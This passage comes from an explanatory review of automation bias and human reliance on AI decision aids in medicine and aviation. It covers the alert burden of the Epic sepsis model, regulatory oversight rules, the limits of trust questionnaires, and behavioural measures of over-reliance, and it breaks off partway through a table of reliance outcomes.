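One remedy is to hand the automated task back to the person from time to time. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested two ways of deciding when to do this, one based on a model of the operator and the other on the operator's actual performance. Both improved monitoring. A hospital could do this by having doctors read some scans without the AI, although the Polish colonoscopy study suggests that this might not be enough to preserve their unaided skill.

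The evidence on professionals is less direct. Controllers at Shannon accepted more advice in heavy traffic than in light, but all of that advice was safe. Bach and colleagues report that users in a busy hospital may accept an AI's recommendation instead of relying on their training, especially when the AI appears confident. Daily work in air traffic control can't yet provide much evidence, because the tools now in use identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths but don't suggest what to do (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*).

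### Time pressure and the cost of a mistake

The rule that a check is worthwhile only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost can be extended to cover workload and risk:

Minutes needed × cost of each minute < chance that the AI is wrong × cost of the error

Suppose a check takes two minutes, the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and an uncaught error does as much harm as an hour of lost work. The check saves the equivalent of three minutes on average, so it is worthwhile on a quiet day. If patients are waiting and each minute of delay does twice as much harm, the check is equivalent to four lost minutes and is no longer worthwhile. If the error would do ten times as much harm, the check is worthwhile in both situations.

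We would therefore expect people to check less under time pressure and more when an error would be dangerous. A driving experiment supports the second prediction. In *Psychophysiological Modeling of Trust In Technology*, Ajenaghughrure, Sousa and Lamas (2021) had 25 people play a driving game with a self-driving car at four levels of risk, and used joystick movements to measure how much they relied on the car. Trust and reliance both rose when the risk fell. Bach and colleagues add that people relied on the car significantly more when there was no risk than when the risk was high or very high.

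Nobody could be hurt in the game, so the effect might be larger or smaller on a real road. The result also doesn't show that people relied on the car more appropriately when the risk was high. If the car drives better than the person, taking over in a dangerous situation makes an accident more likely. To tell caution from under-reliance, the researchers would have had to compare the results of participants' interventions with what the car would have done on its own.

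Perceived risk can also affect which advice people believe. In one study in the review by Bach and colleagues, users trusted an AI more when it diagnosed a tumour as malignant than as benign. In another, users preferred false alarms to misses because they thought a miss would do more harm. This preference is often reasonable, but it makes a false diagnosis of cancer harder to reject than a false all-clear.

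In an emergency, risk and time pressure conflict, because an error would do more harm but there is less time to find it. People can also over-rely on an aid without either pressure. In the diversion experiment, the pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic had about an hour of flight left.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how a deployed system can add to its users' workload. It scores each patient every 15 minutes, and hospitals can set it to alert staff when the score passes a threshold. In the independent evaluation described earlier, the first version missed most sepsis cases, and most of its alerts were false. It flagged nearly one in five patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

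Even correct alerts often came too late to help much. Of the 6,971 hospital stays with an alert, only 183 involved patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to assess about 38 patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have improved.

Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. Staff may have responded to some of the other 87% by going to the patient without acknowledging the alert on the computer. Mirugwe attributes the low figure to workload as much as to the model's failures.

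Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. To compare the health systems, the researchers chose a threshold for each that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases analyzed.

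| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at all four systems. At the same 60% detection rate, only 7% to 14% of the patients the old version flagged developed sepsis. But at five minutes per alert, staff using the new version would still spend about 1 hour 45 minutes to 3 hours on alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. The actual time may be lower, because many alerts are for patients staff have just assessed.

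The thresholds also show why a hospital can't copy another's settings. At Michigan, a threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of cases, and perhaps far fewer.

The last row of the table means the model would catch less than 60% of all sepsis cases. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before a usable score was available. If we count those patients as missed, the model would catch about 42% of cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. But many of them may have been visibly ill on arrival, in which case an alert would have added little.

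Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show that the measured alert burden depends heavily on how alerts are counted. They studied 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area while the second version of Epic's sepsis model ran in the background without alerting anyone. It caught 62% of sepsis cases at the threshold Epic suggested for initial evaluation. There were about 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted each patient once, and about 24 when they assessed the predictions hour by hour. The second figure is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience.

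Hospitals often reduce the burden of alerts by muting further ones about a patient for several hours. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours substantially cut the number of alerts, and they recommend such strategies. But Tuttle and colleagues found that muting made the model worse at telling patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. Its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

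The likely reason is that an early false alert mutes a later true one. The model typically alerted only two hours before sepsis began, so an eight-hour mute could easily cover the whole period when a warning would have been useful. Tuttle and colleagues tested a version that had not been tuned to local patients, and a tuned one might do better. A hospital that mutes alerts should count how many true ones it mutes.

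An alarm that often gives false alerts may still save lives. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* compares patients at one health system before and after staff could see Epic's predictions. After the change, 1.21% of patients died in hospital, compared with the 1.82% predicted by a statistical model based on the earlier period. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted, which is reassuring because false alerts could have led to unnecessary treatment.

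The fall in deaths is too large for the alerts to convincingly explain all of it. At the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, patients with sepsis accounted for 46% of hospital deaths. If the proportion was similar here, the alerts would have had to prevent more than 70% of sepsis deaths to reduce total deaths by a third. The period with alerts also lasted only four months, from late August to December, so other differences between the two periods probably contributed.

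By August 2025, 731 hospitals belonging to 95 organisations were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original, according to Epic figures that Wong and colleagues report. Responding to a critical review of its models, Epic told TechTarget that most of the research covered first-generation versions. That is a fair defence of the new version, but not of the original, which many hospitals still use.

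### Patients the aid was not built for

An aid can also fail because people use it for a task its designers did not intend. For example, the blood transfusion calculator, one of the few mature systems in the review by Bach and colleagues, recommends how many units of red blood cells an adult needs to reach a blood level the clinician has chosen. Its designers did not intend it for patients with internal bleeding or sickle cell disease, or for ordering blood before scheduled surgery.

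For *Clinicians’ Perceptions of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Blood Utilization Calculator*, Choudhury, Asan and Medow (2022) interviewed ten clinicians who had used the calculator at least weekly for a year or more. Some were unsure when it applied and had used it for children or for patients with sickle cell disease. When it performed poorly, they thought less of it and had to work around it to order the blood they wanted, which slowed them down. For ordinary adult patients, they found it easy to use and said it saved mental effort.

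These clinicians at least noticed that something was wrong. A plausible but wrong number for a child would be more dangerous because nothing about it would prompt clinicians to check it. Ten interviews can't show how often either kind of error occurred or whether it harmed any patients.

Acceptance rates are also hard to interpret when clinicians use a tool outside its intended scope. *Factors influencing clinicians' willingness to use an AI-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians accepted only about 49% of the calculator's recommendations. The low rate may reflect severe under-reliance, since the calculator was more consistent than clinicians in earlier research, but clinicians were right to reject any recommendations for patients it was not built for. A hospital would have to separate out those rejections before it could tell whether its staff trusted the calculator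 too little.

Choudhury, Asan and Medow suggest that the software could check the patient's record and either warn the user or switch itself off when the patient is outside its scope. Switching off is safer when the limit is clear, such as a minimum age. A warning would suit less certain cases but would add to the alerts staff already see.

Users sometimes use a tool for a purpose its designers could have planned for but didn't. In one study reviewed by Bach and colleagues, pathologists had a map of the AI's predictions meant for assessing the model's performance, but they used it to look for suspicious areas and double-check their own diagnoses. This may well have been useful, but a map good enough for judging a model's overall performance isn't necessarily reliable for an individual patient.

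### Who gets the blame?

A doctor who overrides an AI may have to justify that decision in court. Bach and colleagues note that people still disagree about whether the clinician, the developer or someone else should be liable when AI-assisted care goes wrong. In the studies they reviewed, medical practitioners said legal liability affected whether they would buy or use a system.

Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study of how jurors might assign blame, which Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues published in Nature Health in March 2026. The researchers gave 282 mock jurors a hypothetical malpractice case in which a radiologist missed an abnormality that an AI had detected. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI's result and then again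 with it.

Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist failed in the duty of care after reading the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice. Both versions had the same missed diagnosis, so jurors were judging how the radiologist worked as well as the outcome. If half of the jurors saw each version, a gap this large would very rarely occur by chance.

The result gives doctors a reason to agree with an AI that has flagged something. If a radiologist dismisses a flag that seems almost certainly wrong and is mistaken, a lawyer can show the jury that the AI found the abnormality. If the radiologist orders another scan and it shows nothing, the patient loses some time and perhaps receives some radiation, but is unlikely to sue. The legally safest choice for the doctor may therefore be to follow up a flag even when the follow-up isn't worthwhile for the patient.

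The study measured jurors' verdicts, so it doesn't show that doctors respond this way. Fear of blame could also make a doctor more careful, and a second look at a flagged area will sometimes find a real abnormality. The incentive becomes harmful when doctors order tests they believe are unnecessary or stop using their own judgement.

Reading the scan twice reduces this pressure somewhat, because it helps doctors show they considered the case independently. The same order of steps also made veterinary radiologists slightly less likely to follow wrong advice. But more than half of the jurors still blamed the radiologist who read the scan twice. A doctor could also do a cursory first reading just to create a record of it.

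AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, points out that reading twice might not reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality. The study's results may not apply to real trials, where jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence together.

Liability could also encourage omission errors. If jurors are more forgiving when the AI also found nothing, a radiologist has less to fear from missing an unmarked tumour than a marked one. To get doctors to search the whole image, a hospital would have to counter that incentive, for example by auditing some scans on which the AI found nothing.

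### What regulators require

Most rules on human oversight lean toward requiring only that users are informed and able to intervene. Regulators could instead require evidence that users catch an AI's errors.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

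These conditions are sensible, but a system can meet them while its users still follow most of its wrong advice, as Skitka's students did even though they knew their aid could fail. The word "effectively" could be read more strictly, as requiring developers to show that oversight works. But Article 14 does not set an acceptable rate of missed errors or require an experiment with planted errors. Mirugwe also notes that the Act does not yet specify trials that measure outcomes. European medical device law separately requires clinical evidence, but not specifically evidence that doctors catch the device's mistakes.

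Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as using a camera to recognise a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. In Skitka's experiment, pairs working together made as many errors as people working alone. Separate checks might lead to fewer errors, provided the second person doesn't know what the first decided.

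The EU AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for its rules on most high-risk systems and August 2027 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

In the United States, the main question for a clinical decision aid is whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. The law exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals. Among other conditions, the software must be intended to let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions to say that it does not intend to enforce device requirements for some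 software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The exemption therefore depends on whether clinicians can review the reasons for a recommendation, not on evidence that they do so or that it helps them. The chest X-ray experiments give reason for doubt, because clinicians who could see a biased model's faulty reasoning still followed much of its advice. In the 2022 version of the guidance, the FDA also warned that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users don't have time to consider other information adequately.

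Software that the FDA does regulate may face a harder test. For some aids that mark suspicious areas on medical images, the agency's guidance describes studies in which doctors read the same images with and without the aid. These studies come closer to measuring the aid's effect on decisions, but doctors can do well on average and still tend to miss whatever the aid leaves unmarked. Many devices are not tested this way. Mirugwe reports that 96.4% of AI medical devices in the US were cleared without clinical trial evidence through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

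The AI Act mostly affects aviation indirectly, by requiring the EU to take the Act's standards into account when it writes aviation rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 on AI that assists or works with people, and proposed more detailed specifications in November 2025. EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an AI application produces its results, at the right level of detail and at the right time (quoted in Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025, *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*). EASA distinguishes explanations for pilots and controllers from those for developers and auditors.

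The timing requirement is valuable because a controller in heavy traffic may have no time for an explanation that would be useful afterwards. But this definition, too, leaves out how people use the information they receive, so a display could meet it without helping a controller reject unsafe advice.

Aviation has a tradition of testing people and equipment together. To certify a large aircraft in Europe, a manufacturer must show that trained crews can safely perform their tasks with the cockpit equipment, often through simulator evaluations with pilots. Air traffic controllers must also pass simulator exercises during training. Carvell and colleagues adapted the exercises used by NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, to assess AI agents. Instructors graded each agent on safety, planning and other skills.

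That assessment tests how well an AI controls traffic alone. A regulator could use similar exercises to test a controller working with an AI, with some unsafe recommendations mixed in with the good ones. Instructors could run the exercises in both light and heavy traffic, since a controller who catches every error in a quiet sector may miss some in a busy one.

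## What do questionnaires reveal about trust, and what do they miss?

Researchers can plant errors in an exercise to measure how often users catch bad advice, but most have asked users for their opinions instead. Of the 24 studies reviewed by Bach and colleagues, 16 used only subjective measures, meaning users' own reports in questionnaires and interviews. Seven also used objective measures, such as task time or heart rate. The remaining study, which tested the hazard-awareness chatbot for construction workers, used only an objective measure, eye movements.

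The line between subjective and objective measures is not always clear. One of the 16 "subjective" studies tested how accurately four radiologists classified mammograms with different kinds of AI help. Objective measures don't necessarily show how much people rely on AI either. The eight studies that used them mostly recorded times, collisions, the software's own accuracy or signals from the body. Only the driving game experiment logged how often people used the AI instead of taking control themselves, and the review lists no study that counted how often users followed wrong advice.

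### Why researchers ask for ratings

Bach and colleagues suggest that researchers favour ratings because they show whether users will accept a system and what would make them more willing to use it. Most of the systems in the review were prototypes, so these were sensible things to ask. A developer who learns that pathologists find a display confusing can fix it before paying for a trial.

Ratings are also easier to collect. To measure over-reliance, researchers need cases with known answers, wrong advice to present, and enough professionals to judge the cases, whereas they can interview a handful of doctors in a week. The studies in the review had between 4 and 129 users. Half had 14 or fewer, and one survey of highway workers raised the average to about 27.

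Fourteen people are enough to find a misplaced button, but too few to estimate an error rate precisely. If each saw one piece of wrong advice and seven followed it, the true over-reliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters.

### Four common questionnaires

Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the best-known trust scale in 2000. They built it from people's judgements about which words relate to trust and distrust, not from observations of how people use machines. Moritz Körber's 2019 questionnaire separates trust from some of its likely causes. NASA-TLX measures workload, and the System Usability Scale measures how easy a product is to use.

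| Questionnaire | What it asks | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury's trust scale | Agreement with 12 statements, five about distrust (the system is deceptive) and seven about trust (the system is reliable) | 1 to 7 for each statement, usually averaged after reversing the distrust items |
| Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire | Agreement with 19 statements about the system's reliability, its predictability, its developers' intentions, the user's familiarity with such systems, the user's general tendency to trust, and trust itself | 1 to 5 for each statement, averaged within each topic |
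| NASA-TLX | Ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration | 0 to 100 for each, combined in a simple or weighted average |
| System Usability Scale | Agreement with ten statements, alternately favourable and unfavourable | 1 to 5 for each statement, converted to a total from 0 to 100 |

The scoring method can change the result. In the weighted version of NASA-TLX, users compare the six items in pairs and choose which contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, and each item's weight is the number of times the user chose it. Suppose a controller gives ratings of 80 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 60 for time pressure, 30 for performance, 70 for effort and 50 for frustration. The simple average is 50. If the controller chose those items 5, 0, 3, 2, 4 and 1 times, the weighted average is about 65. Readers can therefore compare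 scores across studies only if researchers report which version they used.

Altering the questions causes a similar problem. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), on Jian, Bisantz and Drury's scale, warns that changing a validated questionnaire's components can easily undermine it. Many studies don't use a standard questionnaire. Going by the details Bach and colleagues give, four of their 24 studies used a version of NASA-TLX and only three used a published trust scale. The others that asked about trust used interviews or their own questions.

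A questionnaire can be consistent without being valid. Choudhury and colleagues wrote three questions for their study of nurses and physicians, asking how much participants trusted each recommendation, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. People who gave a high answer to one question tended to give high answers to the others (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.87 and 0.96). This shows that the three questions measure something in common, but not that it is trust or that it predicts what people do.

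Researchers often don't specify what they mean by trust. *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (Bach, Khan and colleagues, 2022) found that surveys were the most common way to measure trust in 23 studies, but only seven defined it. Two surveys can therefore both report "trust" when one measured whether people thought the system was accurate and the other measured whether they would like to use it.

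*Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings* (2024) reports that the number of ways to measure trust in automation has grown rapidly, but that researchers have given little thought to how well they perform in operational environments. A twelve-item questionnaire is easy to fill in after a laboratory session, but a pilot can't complete one during an approach. By the time the aircraft is at the gate, the pilot may remember only how the flight ended.

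### Are trust and distrust opposites?

Jian, Bisantz and Drury concluded that trust and distrust are two ends of one dimension, so researchers usually reverse the scores on the distrust items and average all twelve items. In 2008, Randall Spain, Ernesto Bustamante and James Bliss analysed answers to the scale and found that the trust and distrust items formed two separate groups.

Combining trust and distrust into one score can hide mixed feelings. Suppose a pilot considers a route-planning aid very reliable but is wary of it in bad weather, and so gives 6 to all seven trust items and 5 to all five distrust items. With the distrust items reverse-scored, the combined score is 4.75 out of 7, which looks like mild trust. A colleague with no strong views could get nearly the same score. Separate scores would distinguish them, and the pilot's wariness might prompt a check when the weather turns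 bad.

But two groups of answers don't prove that there are two attitudes. People often respond differently to negatively worded statements whatever the topic, for instance because they misread them or dislike calling anything deceptive. That alone could make the five distrust items group together. A better test would be whether distrust scores predict something that trust scores don't, such as how often users check the raw data. Until that is settled, researchers can safely report both scores.

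### Lower trust, but half the wrong advice accepted

The study by Choudhury and colleagues shows why a trust rating can't replace a count of decisions. Participants rated wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower than right ones on the seven-point scale, after adjustment for other factors. They gave these ratings before learning whether the recommendation was right, so they had evidently noticed some difference. Yet, as described earlier, they accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

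The first four recommendations were right and the fifth was wrong. After the fifth, average trust fell from 5.38 to 3.56 in one series of cases and to 3.54 in the other, both below the middle of the scale. Even so, 28 of the 68 participants accepted the wrong recommendation. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that the participants had spotted the error.

Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether each person's trust ratings matched that person's decisions, so the results don't show whether participants followed wrong advice despite distrusting it or because they trusted it. For a less experienced nurse with an easier case, the researchers' model estimates average trust at about 4.8 for right advice and 4.0 for wrong advice. If participants accepted any recommendation they rated 4 or higher, they would accept most of the right ones and roughly half of the wrong ones.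 Trust could then have guided every decision, and the error would have been trusting wrong advice too much.

The remedy for accepting wrong advice depends on whether people trust it. If they trust it too much, they need better ways to recognise that it is wrong. If they distrust it and accept it anyway, something else is stopping them from acting on their doubts, such as time pressure or the lack of a better idea.

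The cases also differed in more than whether the advice was right, so the 0.77-point gap may partly reflect differences between the patients. Participants who had said beforehand that they wanted to use AI also gave higher ratings, by about 0.39 points for each point on a five-point scale of intention. Ratings were about 0.47 points lower when a case seemed at least moderately difficult. If one department trusts an aid more than another does, its staff may therefore be keener on AI or have easier cases.

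### Confidence and usability in the autism study

Leroy and colleagues asked clinicians to rate their confidence in each decision from 0 to 2. Ratings averaged 1.33 with the AI and 1.09 without it. The researchers call this difference significant in their discussion, but the p-value was .058, just above the usual cut-off of .05. (One passage gives it as 0.58, which doesn't fit the other figures.) They also treated the 84 decisions as independent, although each of the 21 clinicians made four of them, so the true p-value could be somewhat higher or lower.

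The rise in confidence is plausibly a real effect, but a larger study should check it. A p-value of .06 is only slightly weaker evidence than one of .05. Clinicians were no less confident when the AI's suggestion was wrong (1.40) than when it was right (1.31), though only ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion.

The clinicians also rated ten statements that closely follow the System Usability Scale. Each answer earns 0 to 4 points, with 4 for the most favourable, and researchers multiply the total by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100. The published answers give an average score of about 70. Typical products score about 68, so the clinicians found the software about as usable as most. Nineteen of the 21 agreed that most people would learn it very quickly.

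Despite that score, the clinicians were, if anything, less accurate with the AI than without it. The score can also hide problems with particular features. A slider that set how strictly the AI matched behaviours to the diagnostic criteria confused some participants, although moving it could change the suggested diagnosis. None of the ten statements is about whether users understand what the AI is doing. Similarly, participants in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues handled wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

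### What the body can add

Unlike questionnaire ratings, physiological measures don't depend on users' memory or self-knowledge, and the two sometimes produce different results. *Towards evaluating the impact of swarm robotic control strategy* (Paas, Coffey and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of controlling a group of small drones. Bach and colleagues report that the 40 participants rated a tangible control as more mentally demanding than a digital one, but their heart-rate variability showed no added load. Heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, usually falls when people concentrate hard.

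The participants may have been right. An unfamiliar physical control may be awkward or frustrating in ways that NASA-TLX measures but heart measurements may not show. Movement and breathing also affect the heart, so they could have hidden the effect of a small increase in mental effort. Either way, a designer would have reason to take the complaint seriously, because operators may avoid a control that feels tiring.

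Physiological signals are most useful for their timing. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 volunteers directed groups of robots while sensors recorded their heart rate and skin conductance, which increases with sweating. Both rose at critical moments, such as when a resource was unavailable and the volunteers had to send robots to find an alternative. The volunteers completed the NASA-TLX and System Usability Scale questionnaires only after each trial, so their answers could have reflected an overall impression and missed a brief crisis.

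Eye tracking comes closer to measuring reliance than questionnaires do because it records what people look at. Wickens and colleagues, for example, found that drone pilots looked at the gauges more often when their alerts tended to miss failures. A questionnaire might have shown that the pilots were worried, but not how much they checked. However, people can look straight at a tumour without recognising it. Eye tracking also can't distinguish people who ignore a gauge because they trust the alerts from people who are too busy to look.

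None of these signals measures trust directly. A racing heart may be caused by fear of the machine, fear of the situation or recent exercise. Brain recordings that indicate a lower workload are also ambiguous, as in the heat map experiment with controllers in Toulouse.

Researchers can train a model to estimate trust from several signals at once. The driving-game researchers tried this with brain activity, skin conductance and facial muscle activity. Such a model could track trust from second to second without interrupting the driver, which no questionnaire can do. But it has to learn from examples in which the level of trust is already known, usually from questionnaires or behaviour, so it can't settle whether the questionnaire measured the right thing.

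### How well do trust ratings predict reliance?

Trust questionnaires poorly predict who will depend more on automation. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation between them was quite low.

Some individual studies find a stronger link. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how often participants followed the AI's recommendations (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). If both measures follow a bell curve, about 64 out of 100 people with above-average trust would also follow the AI more than average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. A hospital that used the questionnaire to identify staff likely to over-rely on AI would misjudge many of them.

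How well a questionnaire predicts reliance also depends on the kind of trust it measures. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of conversational AI, measured several dimensions of trust, and only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance. Its effect was less than half as strong as that of the opinion participants held before the conversation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which people's general propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI. A questionnaire about a specific system's competence is therefore more likely to predict reliance than one about personality or warm feelings.

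Ratings and behaviour may also change at different speeds. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, conclude from six studies that a fall in reported trust doesn't consistently bring a matching fall in reliance. Most of the six did not measure reliance after an error, so the conclusion rests mainly on two. In one, Klingbeil and colleagues found that after people saw the AI make mistakes, their reliance fell less than their trust. In the other, Fahnenstich and colleagues found that higher risk affected people's reported trust more than their reliance on the AI.

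The same gap appeared in a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke, described in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024). Information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice.

The gap exists partly because trust is only one influence on reliance. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, also lists the automation's accuracy, task difficulty and the user's past experience with the automation. Convenience may be another influence. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but they relied on it more than on the human experts they trusted because social barriers kept them from asking those experts.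 Similarly, a junior doctor on a night shift might consult an AI of doubtful quality to avoid waking a senior colleague.

Trust may still affect reliance even though the average correlation is low. If everyone in an experiment uses the same aid for an hour, their trust may not differ enough to produce a strong correlation. A person's reliance could also rise and fall with their own trust even if trusting people don't rely on the aid more than sceptical people do. To find out, researchers would have to repeatedly ask the same people to rate their trust and compare each rating with the decision that follows.

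Even if trust ratings correlated perfectly with how often people follow an AI's recommendations, they would not show whether people reject the wrong ones. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and two doctors each follow 80. The first doctor rejects all 10 wrong recommendations and 10 right ones. The second rejects 20 right ones and follows all 10 wrong ones. They rely on the AI equally often and might give it the same trust rating, but the first doctor's over-reliance rate, the share of wrong recommendations followed, is 0% and the second's is 100%.

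### What only users can report

Ratings are the natural way to measure a user's experience. Pathologists who find a tool exhausting may stop using it, however accurate it is. Bach and colleagues argue that researchers should combine subjective and objective measures because each can reveal what the other misses.

Interviews can also turn up problems that nobody thought to measure. In one study in their review, a robot that helps people with Parkinson's disease sort their medication did well in tests with students. Patients then said that the robot's procedure differed from their own, which confused them and made them doubt that they would use it every day. A count of sorting errors might have shown that there was a problem, but it wouldn't have shown what to change.

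Repeated trust ratings might give a simple warning that an AI is getting worse. In the heart sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, participants' trust fell as the AI deteriorated, although most of them did not report a change in the system when asked. A hospital that collected a short rating every week might notice such a fall before anyone complained. It would then have to test the AI, because trust can also fall for other reasons.

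## How can good and bad reliance be measured from behaviour?

A person's trust in an AI can fall while they keep following its bad advice, so researchers measuring reliance have to record decisions. Most use a two-step protocol, in which people decide alone, see the AI's advice and then keep or change their answer. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) adapted the protocol from older research on how people use advice from other people.

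The first answer matters because, as with the dermatologists described earlier, people who end up agreeing with wrong advice may have been wrong from the start. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out cases where the AI merely confirms the first answer, and calculate two rates from the rest:

- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice
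- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

A perfect user would score 100% on both. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will, because some of an AI's errors are random and have no pattern a user could learn to recognise.

Besides the over-reliance and under-reliance rates defined earlier, researchers use two other simple measures:

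- Agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's advice ÷ all cases
- Switch rate = first answers changed to match the AI's ÷ all cases where the two differed

### A worked example

Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI that is right in 80 of them.

| | Cases | User right at first | User right after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 80 | 60 | 75 |
| AI wrong | 20 | 12 | 3 |
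| Total | 100 | 72 | 78 |

When the AI was right, the user kept all 60 of their right answers and corrected 15 of their 20 wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, the user gave up 9 of their 12 right answers. In the other 8 cases where the AI was wrong, the user had made the same mistake, and their answer stayed wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | 78 − 72 | +6 points | The user gave up 9 right answers |
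| Agreement rate | 92 ÷ 100 | 92% | The user already agreed with the AI in 68 cases |
| Switch rate | 24 ÷ 32 | 75% | Nine of the 24 switches were mistakes |
| Over-reliance rate | 17 ÷ 20 | 85% | Eight of the 17 answers were wrong before the advice |
| Under-reliance rate | 5 ÷ 80 | 6% | In 60 of the 80 cases the user had nothing to correct |
| Relative AI reliance | 15 ÷ 20 | 75% | How the user responds to wrong advice |
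| Relative self-reliance | 3 ÷ 12 | 25% | How the user responds to right advice, and the 8 shared mistakes |

The AI made this user more accurate, even though the user went along with 85% of its errors. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance together are more informative than either of these facts. When the user and the AI disagreed, the user switched to the AI's answer 75% of the time, whether the AI was right or wrong. Someone who switched at random in 75% of disagreements would do equally well on average.

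Accuracy rose only because the AI was right in 20 of the 32 disagreements and the user in 12. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, also reports "accuracy with initial disagreement", the share of disagreements that end in a right answer. For these disagreements, it is 18 of 32, or 56%. Always switching to the AI's answer would have given 63%.

### Three ways to label the same outcomes

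The person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible outcomes. In their review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis found three ways of labelling these outcomes. Ten studies took the traditional view and compared only the advice with the final answer. Ten took the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. Two took the dominance view and labelled outcomes by whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

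The last two columns of the table show the outcome counts for the invented example and for the Swedish ear infection experiment by Hedman and colleagues. In that experiment, doctors and students diagnosed eardrum photographs with and without a fictitious AI.

| First answer → advice → final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance | Example | Ear infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → wrong → wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 8 | 411 |
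| Wrong → wrong → right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 44 |
| Wrong → right → wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 5 | 746 |
| Wrong → right → right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 15 | 784 |
| Right → wrong → wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 9 | 174 |
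| Right → wrong → right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 3 | 148 |
| Right → right → wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 284 |
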